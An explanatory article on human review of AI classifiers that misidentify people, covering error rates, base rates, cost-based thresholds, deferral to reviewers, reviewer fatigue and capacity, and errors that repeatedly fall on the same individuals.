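# Human Review of Misidentification by AI Classifiers

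## How a system sorts people and where a human reviewer comes in

Human review of AI classifiers means that a person checks the program's results about other people. A classifier gives each person or account a score and uses it to sort them into categories. Chat services use classifiers to identify users who are probably children or who may be planning violence. Shops and police forces run them on camera images to find faces that resemble those on a stored list, and welfare agencies have used automated sorting to detect fraud. Every such system puts some people in the wrong category, which can lead to a closed account, a stopped payment or a visit from the police. Many operators therefore use human reviewers to stop mistakes before they take effect or undo them afterwards.

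Such mistakes are easy to find in the news. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a fault in the chat platform's systems may have led to around 8,200 erroneous bans from May 2026 onwards. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November Google conceded "a mistake on our part" after its defences against account hijacking had suspended a software developer, whose complaint had gone viral. A bug is different from a bad guess, but the two look alike from the outside, so somebody has to find out why the account was removed.

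### One account, from signal to correction

A hypothetical 34-year-old nurse works nights. She opened her ChatGPT account three weeks ago and uses it at odd hours, mostly for the school algebra she is about to explain to her son. These details of her use are signals for age prediction, which means inferring age from behaviour. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists inputs that include the general topics of a user's conversations, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their pattern of use and the age of their account.

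The classifier uses the signals to compute a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the account looks more like a minor's. Suppose the nurse's account scores 0.71. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person as a member of the category it is looking for, in this case minors. With a threshold of 0.6, the system flags the nurse. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a course on machine learning, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

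After the flag, OpenAI moves the nurse's account into ChatGPT for Teens, a version that cuts back graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and some other material. It can do so even though she gave her true date of birth when she signed up. Her account stays open, and she receives an email and a prompt to prove her age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Proving age with a document is called age verification, while guessing it from a face is called age estimation and is also done by a classifier. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on her account.

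No employee has to look at her case at any point in this sequence. That seems defensible as long as the consequence is mild and she can undo it with a selfie. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to "a safer experience", according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). In effect, it accepts putting some adults in the teen version in order to catch more teenagers.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy has told the service he is 22, and his account scores 0.4. Because this is below the threshold, the service doesn't flag his account or send him an email or prompt. Every step that could correct the mistake happens only after an account crosses the threshold.

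### The two errors

The nurse is wrongly flagged, or a false positive in statistical terms, because she has a flag but does not belong to the category. The boy belongs to the category but has no flag, so he is missed, or a false negative. The invented figures below show the possible outcomes for 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors.

| | Really under 18 | Really an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
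| Flagged as under 18 | 80 (correctly flagged) | 45 (wrongly flagged) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (missed) | 855 (correctly left alone) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all people screened who really belong to the category, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged people whom the system flagged correctly, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate has a different denominator: it is the share of people outside the category who get a flag anyway, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of people inside the category who get none, 20 out of 100, or 20%. (Researchers often report its complement, recall, which is 80% here.)

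The 5% false positive rate and the 36% of flags that are mistaken describe the same 45 adults. An operator who advertises the 5% and a critic who quotes the 36% can both be right, but a reader who hears only "5% error" will trust a single flag far too much.

An operator normally sees only the table's right-hand column, which shows 125 accounts flagged and 875 left alone. To find out how many accounts in each group were classified correctly, someone has to establish the users' ages by some means other than the score.

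### Where a reviewer can stand

In confirmation review, a person checks a flag before the consequence takes effect. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this kind of review for users who may be planning violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones) flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged activity and the surrounding conversation, because automated tools can miss intent or nuance. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. A banned user can appeal.

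If staff of this kind checked the 125 flags in the table, they could clear all 45 wrongly flagged adults. They would not see the 20 minors the system missed, and they could add to that number by cancelling correct flags by mistake. Suppose they clear 40 of the 45 adults and mistakenly clear 8 of the 80 minors. That leaves 77 flags, of which 72 are correct. Precision rises from 64% to 94%, but the number of missed minors also rises, from 20 to 28.

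Appeal review starts later, when the affected person objects and someone checks the decision again. It reaches only flagged people who notice the flag, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. If 15 of the 45 adults object, the other 30 stay flagged however good the review is. Someone the system missed has no flag to object to. Appeals also don't always reach a human. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.

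The operator can learn about the 875 unflagged accounts only if a person looks at some of them. In sampling review, a person checks a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones, to measure errors. A sample of 100 from the table would contain, on average, two missed minors and four or five wrongly flagged adults, so sampling directly helps few individuals. But it lets the operator estimate every cell of the table, which reviewing flagged accounts alone cannot do.

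Content moderation offers an example, though it sorts posts rather than people. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew representative samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, and five months later the researchers checked which ones Twitter had taken down. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Reviewing only the tweets Twitter removed could not have produced that figure. Sampling all tweets is laborious, however, because only 0.29% were hateful, so a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about three.

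Other writers use different terms for these kinds of review. A person who approves each decision is commonly called a *human in the loop*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "on the loop", who steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who reviews aggregate performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which can halt or override a single output, from systemic oversight, which covers many outputs together and can lead to a redesign or retraining of the system. Confirmation review is a form of real-time oversight. Sampling review is systemic, and its natural result is a changed threshold or a better classifier, which may help thousands of people whose cases no reviewer sees.

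### The case for a human reviewer

A classifier's score reflects only the signals its designers included, but a human reviewer can also consider context. The nurse's reviewer could read one message about her son's homework and see at once what the classifier got wrong. Moderation records from Reddit, a site of user-run forums, lend some support to this argument. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 forums and looked closely at cases in which moderators contradicted one another. In 87% of those cases, a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93% of these, the person restored what the bot had just removed. The study treats the last decision as correct, so it shows that people often disagreed with the bots but does not establish that the people were right.

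Misidentification had heavier consequences in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a computer program to accuse claimants of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state's Talent Investment Agency reported on its review of 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The program alone had settled 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589 cases, which the program had started and an investigator had then taken up, the agency reversed 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure what the investigators contributed. In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money to which they were not entitled but had not meant to cheat. Fraud depends on intent, which payment records show poorly.

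A further argument for human review is that a person can respond to cases nobody foresaw. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption holds for almost every patient but fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can set the estimate aside. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, makes the stronger claim that assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, is a form of justice that only human judgment can meaningfully serve. Classifiers work by generalising from earlier cases, so if people are owed this kind of justice, a more accurate classifier does not bring them closer to it.

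A reviewer can also give reasons, and others can hold the reviewer to them. The nurse could ask why she was still in the teen version, hear an answer and dispute it, provided the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the decision. Crootof and colleagues count nine roles that lawmakers might intend when they require a human, and several of these, such as justifying a decision or protecting the dignity of the person it affects, are separate from accuracy. The argument from context depends on error rates, so it would fail if classifiers came to read context better than reviewers do. The arguments from individual justice and from reasons would still hold, but someone would have to say how many extra errors those benefits justify.

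### The case against

The 44% figure from Michigan can support the opposing argument equally well. Investigators had a part in those fraud findings, yet the agency later reversed almost half of them.

Reviewers cost money, and there are rarely enough of them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reviewing the tweets that a classifier ranked highest. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. That is a lot to spend on one kind of content in one language, but it is feasible, and companies that call review too expensive often mean that they would rather spend the money on something else.

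*CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small language model for labelling content, notes that the specialists who can weigh an odd case work so slowly that they reach only a tiny fraction of decisions on a large platform. Frontline reviewers make most of the other human decisions, and their employers largely forbid them to use discretion so that different reviewers will reach the same result. This seriously weakens the argument that human reviewers can take context into account. A reviewer who must apply black-and-white rules to each flag may see that the person flagged really is a nurse but not be allowed to act on it.

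The employers have a reason for the rule, since reviewers who use their judgment disagree. Alipour and colleagues found that about one in seven cases on Reddit was disputed, but most of these disputes were people overruling bots, and only 8% of the disputed sequences began and ended with a human moderator. The hate speech study provides better evidence, because its trained annotators agreed only moderately about where hate begins, even though they worked from the same definition. Individual judgment can also conflict with fairness. Crootof and colleagues favour tailoring decisions to individuals in some settings, but warn that if this becomes the default, the system loses the fairness of treating like cases alike.

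Human review also intrudes on privacy. Reviewers need context to judge a case, and that context consists of what people wrote believing no one was reading. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and confines the work to secure systems, but the reviewers still examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. For a wrongly flagged person, this is a separate harm, because a stranger reads her private messages as a result of a program's mistake. Better review increases this intrusion because it requires reading more of her messages.

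The most damaging objection to human review is that the reviewer may add nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have contradicted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Gaube and colleagues describe the organisational result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. An outsider will find this hard to detect from the approval rate, because a reviewer who approves 98 flags out of 100 may have an excellent classifier or may have stopped checking. To find out which, somebody has to judge a sample of the approved cases afresh.

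## How thresholds, rarity and reviewer time decide the errors

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends on its error rates and, often more, on how rare the category is among the people it screens.

### Rare and common categories

Three numbers determine precision. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate, or recall (1 minus the miss rate), and f the false positive rate. Of all the people screened, a fraction b × d belong to the category and have a flag, while a fraction (1 − b) × f have a flag without belonging to it. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

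precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a chat service screens 100 million accounts for users who are planning violence, and 1 in 100,000 accounts belongs to such a user, for a total of 1,000 real threats. A classifier with a 90% detection rate finds 900 of them and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, it produces 99,999 wrong flags, or about 111 for every correct one. Its precision is then 900 / 100,899, or 0.9%, even though it correctly passes 99.9% of innocent users.

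The same calculation is easier to see through in odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

odds = (b / (1 − b)) × (d / f)

The first factor depends only on rarity and the second only on the classifier. Here d / f is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which is high for a classifier by most standards. But the starting odds are 1 to 99,999, and multiplying them by 900 gives only 1 to 111. Even finding all 1,000 threats would raise precision to only 1%. To make half the flags correct, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from 1,000 per million innocent users to 9 per million.

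The outcome is quite different for a common category. This example assumes that 10% of the 100 million users are minors, and that the classifier misses 12% of them (the miss rate of ChatGPT's age prediction) and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

| | Planning violence | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.001% | 10% |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 8.8 million |
| Missed | 100 | 1.2 million |
| Wrongly flagged | about 100,000 | 4.5 million |
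| Precision | 0.9% | 66% |

The age classifier's false positive rate is fifty times as high, but its flags are far more likely to be correct. It also wrongly flags 45 times as many people, so an operator needs the number of false positives as well as the precision to judge a system's total harm.

People are bad at this arithmetic, even when their work depends on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of breast cancer screening. With a detection rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 10% and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer, but physicians often answer 80%. Psychologists call this mistake base rate neglect. A reviewer who makes it in the threat example will open each file expecting a threat, and will be wrong 111 times out of 112.

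A rule that sounds strict can still flag many innocent people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10 to the power of 35. But the system counts any 15 matches, and an innocent person matches five attributes on average, so the chance of being flagged is about 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would wrongly flag about 226. If the operator doubled the number of attributes and kept the threshold at 15, the average would rise to ten matches and the system would flag about 8% of the city.

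Pollanen counts a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. This test is too harsh, because almost any useful screening of a large population would fail it. Comparing the 226 with the number of real targets is more informative. If there were ten targets, precision would be about 4% even if the system found them all. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that European courts and legislators have struggled to take account of this effect. In its experiment, people were surprisingly accepting of false positives in travel screening, so a large number of wrong flags does not by itself determine whether the public will tolerate a system.

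### The threshold that costs least

An operator can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, and the best place for it depends on what each error costs. Consider first a system without reviewers, in which a flag leads straight to the consequence. Let p be the probability that a particular person belongs to the category, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

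(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.1, so the system should flag even some people who probably do not belong to the category. Elkan (2001) gives the general argument in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. The harm from each error can be measured in money, lost time or the severity of an illness, as long as both errors are on the same scale.

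In the threat example, the average flag has a 0.9% chance of being correct, so under the formula, closing every flagged account without review is justified only if missing a threat is more than 111 times as bad as punishing an innocent user. Many people would say that missing a planned shooting is that much worse. But C_FN should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented, and closing an account may prevent very little of it.

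Elkan shows how easily people make mistakes when assigning costs to decisions. A widely used set of German credit data came with a table that put the cost of refusing a loan at 1 for a good customer and 0 for a bad one, and the cost of lending to a bad customer at 5. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two refusal costs should be equal. Whoever drew up the table counted the lost profit on the good customer as a cost but measured the other entries from a different baseline.

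Some consequences burden everyone who is flagged equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses a scheme from 1922 that assigns a loss of C to every positive prediction, right or wrong, and a loss of L to every miss. If p is the probability that a case is positive, the expected loss is C from acting and p × L from not acting, so the threshold is C / L. This scheme fits a demand for a selfie, which takes adults and minors alike a minute. If that minute counts as a loss of 1 and an undetected minor as a loss of 50, the service should ask everyone whose probability of being a minor is above 2%.

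Costs can also differ from case to case, which makes a single threshold a mistake. In another of Elkan's examples, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment of x dollars earns 2% of x if it is legitimate and loses all of x if it is not. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

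The formula does not specify whose harm should count. A company bears part of the harm from a scandal over a missed minor but hardly any of an adult's irritation at being treated as a child. Suppose a miss has a weight of 20. A company that gives the adult's trouble a weight of 1 will set the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.05, while the adult, who gives it a weight of 10, would want 10/30, or about 0.33. Both calculations are correct. People who disagree about a threshold are usually disagreeing about these weights, so an operator who publishes an error rate without them omits the part that people could dispute.

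Everything above also assumes that p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't. Developers commonly train on data in which the rare category is far more frequent than in the real population, so that the classifier has enough examples to learn from. Elkan proves a correction for this that holds when only the proportions of the two groups have changed. It converts the score to odds, divides by the base rate odds in the training data, and multiplies by the base rate odds in the real population. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of threats and innocent users gives an account a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. Among the 100 million accounts, the base rate odds are 1 to 99,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the true odds are 99 to 99,999. That is a probability of about one in a thousand, although the reviewer sees "0.99" on the screen.

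A language model's apparent confidence can mislead in the same way. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. On a set of medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, they were right 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one.

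### Review as a third choice

Besides acting or not acting, the system can hand a doubtful case to a person. Engineers call this a reject option because the program makes no decision on the case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1970, when C. K. Chow published what is now called Chow's rule.

Let review cost R per case, and assume for now that the reviewer never errs. With both errors costing 100 and R at 5, there are three expected costs to compare:

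- taking action automatically costs 100 × (1 − p)
- leaving the person alone costs 100 × p
- sending the case to review costs 5

Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the person alone when 5 < 100 × p, or p > 0.05. It has a lower expected loss than automatic action when 5 < 100 × (1 − p), or p < 0.95. The reviewer should therefore see every case with p between 0.05 and 0.95. Review starts at the lower threshold, and automatic action starts at the upper one. If the loss from review were 50 or more, no cases would go to review, because even at p = 0.5 the expected loss from deciding without it is only 50.

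The rule is practical partly because it does not require a precise score for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the operator needs to know only where a case falls relative to the two thresholds, so a case far above the upper one is treated the same at 0.96 as at 0.99. Errors in the probability do matter near the thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best available when such errors occur, and proposes separate thresholds for each category.

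Real reviewers make mistakes. Let u be the share of wrong flags that the reviewer accepts and v the share of right flags that the reviewer rejects. Sending a case to review now costs the fee plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors:

R + u × C_FP × (1 − p) + v × C_FN × p

Suppose the reviewer accepts 20% of wrong flags and rejects 33% of right ones. With the same costs as before, this comes to 5 + 20 × (1 − p) + 33 × p, or 25 + 13p. Review beats leaving the person alone when

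25 + 13p < 100p, so 25 < 87p, so p > 0.29

and it beats automatic action when

25 + 13p < 100 − 100p, so 113p < 75, so p < 0.66

The review band has shrunk from nine tenths of the scale to little more than a third. If we treat the scores of the nurse and the 15-year-old boy from the earlier example as probabilities, the nurse, at 0.71, falls inside the perfect reviewer's band but outside this one. Putting her in the teen version without review therefore has the lowest expected loss. The boy, at 0.4, falls inside both bands. A single threshold of 0.6 missed him, but now a reviewer has a 67% chance of catching him.

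This result weakens the case for relying on human review to protect people who are wrongly flagged. A mediocre reviewer is worth consulting only about cases with mid-range scores, and the wrongly flagged nurse has a fairly high score, so the nurse's case may fall outside that range.

A reviewer's two error rates depend on both how well the reviewer can tell right flags from wrong ones and how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting a flag. A colleague who is equally good at telling them apart but wants more evidence before rejecting one might accept 33% of wrong flags and reject 20% of right ones. That would move the band up to between 0.34 and 0.71, just far enough to send the nurse's case to a person. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to spot errors separately from the evidence required for rejection, in AI models checking other models'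 recommendations. When the recommendation came with a longer account of how the work had been done, the checkers still caught almost every planted error, but one of them rejected 96% of the correct recommendations instead of 58%. Its ability to spot errors had held up, but it needed less evidence to reject a recommendation, and a single accuracy figure would not have separated the two.

If a missed threat costs 10,000 and the other figures stay the same, the band for the imperfect reviewer runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The average flag in the threat example, at 0.9%, falls within it and should go to a reviewer. But above 2.2% the calculation favours automatic action, even against people who are almost 98% likely to be innocent, because the reviewer would miss a third of the real threats and each miss counts so heavily. Few would accept that as a policy for police reports. Anyone who rejects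 it either disputes the 10,000 or believes, as Binns does, that people are owed an individual judgment whatever the average cost, and it is better to say which.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejection for ambiguity, when a case lies between the categories, from rejection for novelty, when it resembles neither. Sending only scores near the middle of the scale to human review catches only ambiguous cases. A user unlike any in the training data can receive a score of 0.02 or 0.99 and never reach a reviewer, who would have noticed that the case was unusual.

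### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as equally good at everything. In practice, a reviewer may be excellent with accounts in her own language and useless with slang she has never met. Learning to defer is the machine-learning successor to the reject option, and it trains the program to predict where the human will do better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule in its basic form, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag put on a firmer mathematical footing in 2020. If all errors cost the same and review is free, the system should defer when

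P(reviewer is right about this case) ≥ P(classifier's best guess is right)

For the nurse, the right-hand side is 0.71. The reviewer described above would be right about an average case at that score with probability 0.71 × 0.67 + 0.29 × 0.80, or about 0.708, which is just below the classifier's 0.71. So there is no reason to defer based on the average. But if past cases show that reviewers get 90% of accounts right when the conversations are about homework, since a parent's messages read differently from a child's, then the system should defer. The reviewer can even be more accurate than the best possible classifier built from the same signals, because she may know things the signals leave out.

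To train such a system, developers add an extra output, "defer", to the list of categories. For each past case, training raises the score of the true category, and also raises the score of "defer" if the human got that case right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest score. The method therefore needs past cases that record both the human's decision and the true category. The true category is easy to establish for images of cats and lorries, but it is seldom known for users who may be planning violence. This lack of data is a greater obstacle to using the method on people than any mathematical difficulty.

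Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so u rose from 17% to 28%. With v held at 33% and the earlier costs, the band worth sending to such a reviewer narrows from 0.26–0.67 to 0.35–0.64 by late morning. The system that Mou and colleagues built tracks whether the reviewer's latest decisions were right and defers less when they get worse. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers were simulated. A real operator would have to verify decisions quickly to keep the tracking up to date.

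In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as they handle more cases. After the warm-up, each case sent to review makes the reviewer slightly less accurate on all the later ones. Their system also keeps the human's share of the cases between an upper and a lower limit, and in simulations it was more accurate than earlier methods that used the human equally often. The simulated reviewer does not recover until the next day, so the model can't be used to test whether breaks would help.

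### When reviewers run out of time

The fee R reflects limited reviewer time as well as wages, because an operator usually has a fixed number of reviewers and cannot add hours whenever a case deserves them. At ten minutes a case, the 100,899 flags in the threat example take 1,008,990 minutes, or about 2,100 reviewer-days of eight hours each. A reviewer gets through 48 flags a day and sees a real threat about once every two and a third days. Reviewing the 13.3 million age flags this way would take about 277,000 reviewer-days, which is why those flags are checked with a selfie instead.

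Suppose the service has 20 reviewers and the flags arrive over a month of 21 working days. The reviewers have 420 reviewer-days, enough for 20,160 cases at ten minutes each, or one flag in five. If the manager insists that they review every flag, the time per case drops to two minutes. Otherwise they take the highest scores first, and the real threshold becomes the score of the 20,160th case, regardless of the official one. If 600 of the 900 detected threats are in that top fifth (an invented but fairly generous figure), precision among the reviewed cases rises from 0.9% to 3%. That will look like progress in a monthly report, but the number of missed threats has risen from 100 to 400.

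Raising the lower edge of the band because of a staff shortage implicitly gives missed threats less weight, even though nobody decided they matter less. With a perfect reviewer, that edge is R / C_FN. If it rises from 0.002 to 0.01 while R stays at 5, the implied cost of a miss falls from 2,500 to 500.

For years, starting in April 2004, U.S. Bank's software for detecting money laundering produced a fixed number of certain alerts each month, whereas a risk-based threshold would have let the number vary, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). The bank's parent company accepted the Department of Justice's allegation that the caps were "based on staffing levels and resources". The Department also found that the bank employed 32 investigators for this work when it had more than $340 billion in assets. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's agency for financial crime, concluded that the bank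 had willfully violated the law.

The bank could see the effect of the caps through "below threshold" tests, in which staff examined transactions that had fallen just short of triggering an alert. The tests showed that the bank was failing to detect a large number of suspicious transactions. According to the regulator, the bank stopped running the tests in April 2012.

Some shortage of reviewers is unavoidable, and researchers have recently studied how to ration their time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds and send the cases between them to people. Lykouris and Weng object that the flow of posts and the number of reviewers at work both fluctuate, so a fixed band sometimes overloads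 reviewers and sometimes leaves them idle. They also object to choosing cases by average harm alone. Posts that are all mildly annoying may have the same average harm as posts that are mostly harmless but occasionally disastrous, and a reviewer's time is better spent on the second kind. Their rule sends a post to review when the expected loss from trusting the classifier outweighs the delay that reviewing it would add, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

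Saketos and colleagues work out the best policy for a queue of limited length. Let h be the probability that the model's answer is right, c the cost of an error, q the number of cases waiting and M(q) the full cost of adding one more, which is the review fee plus the extra waiting it causes. The system should defer when c × (1 − h) > M(q), or equivalently when

h < 1 − M(q) / c

In the simulations, an error carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25 and each waiting case 0.03 per round, and the reviewer finishes a case in 35% of rounds. If the reviewer cleared every case at once, the system would defer any answer less than 75% likely to be right. In the last round, where the calculation is simplest, the cut-off is 69% with an empty queue, 44% with three cases waiting and 9% with seven, when the system defers only cases in which the classifier is almost certainly wrong. The threshold still depends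 on staffing, as it did at U.S. Bank, but it follows a stated rule that anyone can inspect, and it rises again when the queue clears. These cut-offs also assume that the reviewer is always right, and a fallible reviewer should receive even fewer cases.

Limited review also limits what the operator can learn, because only reviewed cases show whether the model was right. If the model happens to do well on the first few cases in a group, the system can wrongly classify the group as safe and stop sending its cases to reviewers, so the mistake is never found. To counter this, Saketos and colleagues' method assumes that the model is worse than its record suggests until enough cases have been reviewed. On the medical questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, trusting that confidence led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method.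 *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn who is good at which tasks while keeping each person within a long-run workload limit, and reports finding no earlier work that did both.

The time each review takes can also be changed. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on American food benefits before payment. The study compared a score that ranks whole cases by risk with an AI tool that flags a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. In the simulation, a reviewer with only the risk score needed ten minutes to search each part of a file and corrected the errors there half the time. With a specific flag, the reviewer needed five minutes and succeeded 80% of the time. Among states that met the federal error target both with the score alone and with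 the score and tool combined, the score alone cost about seven times as much in the median state.

Those times and success rates are assumptions, and they account for much of the gap, because they alone make a minute spent on a real error 3.2 times as productive. Varying them did not overturn the result in most states, but nobody has yet shown that an AI tool finds such errors as reliably as it does in the simulation. The principle is still plausible, because a flag that names the suspicious message gives the reviewer somewhere to start, whereas she would have to read everything if she had only a score of 0.71. But such a flag saves time only on errors that leave a trace in the file. Income from a job that the applicant never mentioned produces no discrepancy, and the AI tool in the simulation never flags it.

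## Why errors fall on the same people

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of adults every month. If it picks them at random each time, about 46% of adults will have been wrongly flagged at least once after a year. If it flags the same 5% every month, the monthly error rate is the same, but those adults will have to prove their age twelve times a year while the other 95% never have to. Real systems fall between these cases, because a classifier that receives much the same signals about a person each time tends to repeat its mistake.

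### People a system repeatedly gets wrong

Doddington, Liggett and colleagues introduced the usual vocabulary for this problem in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (1998). They analysed a test by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which programs had to decide whether a recording came from a particular speaker. Sheep are the ordinary speakers for whom a program works well. Goats are speakers it often fails to recognise as themselves. Lambs are easy to imitate, so the program often mistakes other people for them. Wolves are speakers it often mistakes for other people. The imitation need not be deliberate. In a face search, a wolf is a passer-by who happens to look like many people on the watchlist, and a lamb is a listed person whom many passers-by resemble.

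Doddington and colleagues tested the assumption that all speakers were equally easy to recognise, and firmly rejected it. They also reported that the quarter of speakers who were hardest to recognise accounted for 75% of the misses. That figure is less certain because it comes from a ranking of 39 women, and the data held only 535 trials in which a recording was compared with its true speaker, so a miss rate of 1% amounts to about five misses at most. They thought speakers were more likely to vary along a continuum than to fall into separate classes, and warned that some of the differences might come from the telephones.

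A more recent measurement with faces supports the same conclusion. A system that lets each person enrol only once has to compare every new face with all those on file. In *BioBind* (2026), the false match rate for single pairs implied that 98% of new people would wrongly match somebody if the comparisons were independent. The measured figure was 83%, so 17% of people had no false match, instead of 2%. The most likely explanation is that some faces falsely match many others, so the same number of false matches affects fewer people.

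However, whether someone is a goat or a wolf can also depend on the system and what it measures. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) ran twelve tests on one set of iris images and found that who fell into each category depended on the system's settings as well as on the people. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) notes that face and fingerprint recognition each have their own troublesome individuals. So someone whom a face system keeps mistaking for a thief may have no trouble with a fingerprint reader, and a second check helps most when it measures a different trait.

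Shared names cause the same problem, even when the people don't resemble each other. Finnish law lets the authorities compare air passengers' names with police, border guard and customs databases. If the comparison uses the name alone, a traveller who shares her name with a listed person produces a match on every trip. An officer has to check the match and may clear her in a minute, but her next booking starts the process again unless somebody records the result where the system will use it. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* cites an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year in the EU, which assumes 99.9% accuracy. That could mean 500,000 travellers flagged once, or 50,000 flagged ten times each.

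The same study surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults to estimate how many false alarms people would accept. Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers that included between 1 and 30 false alarms, then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers for air travel (12.9%) and 22 for sea travel (11.1%). Both rates are more than a hundred times the 0.1% used in the EU estimate.

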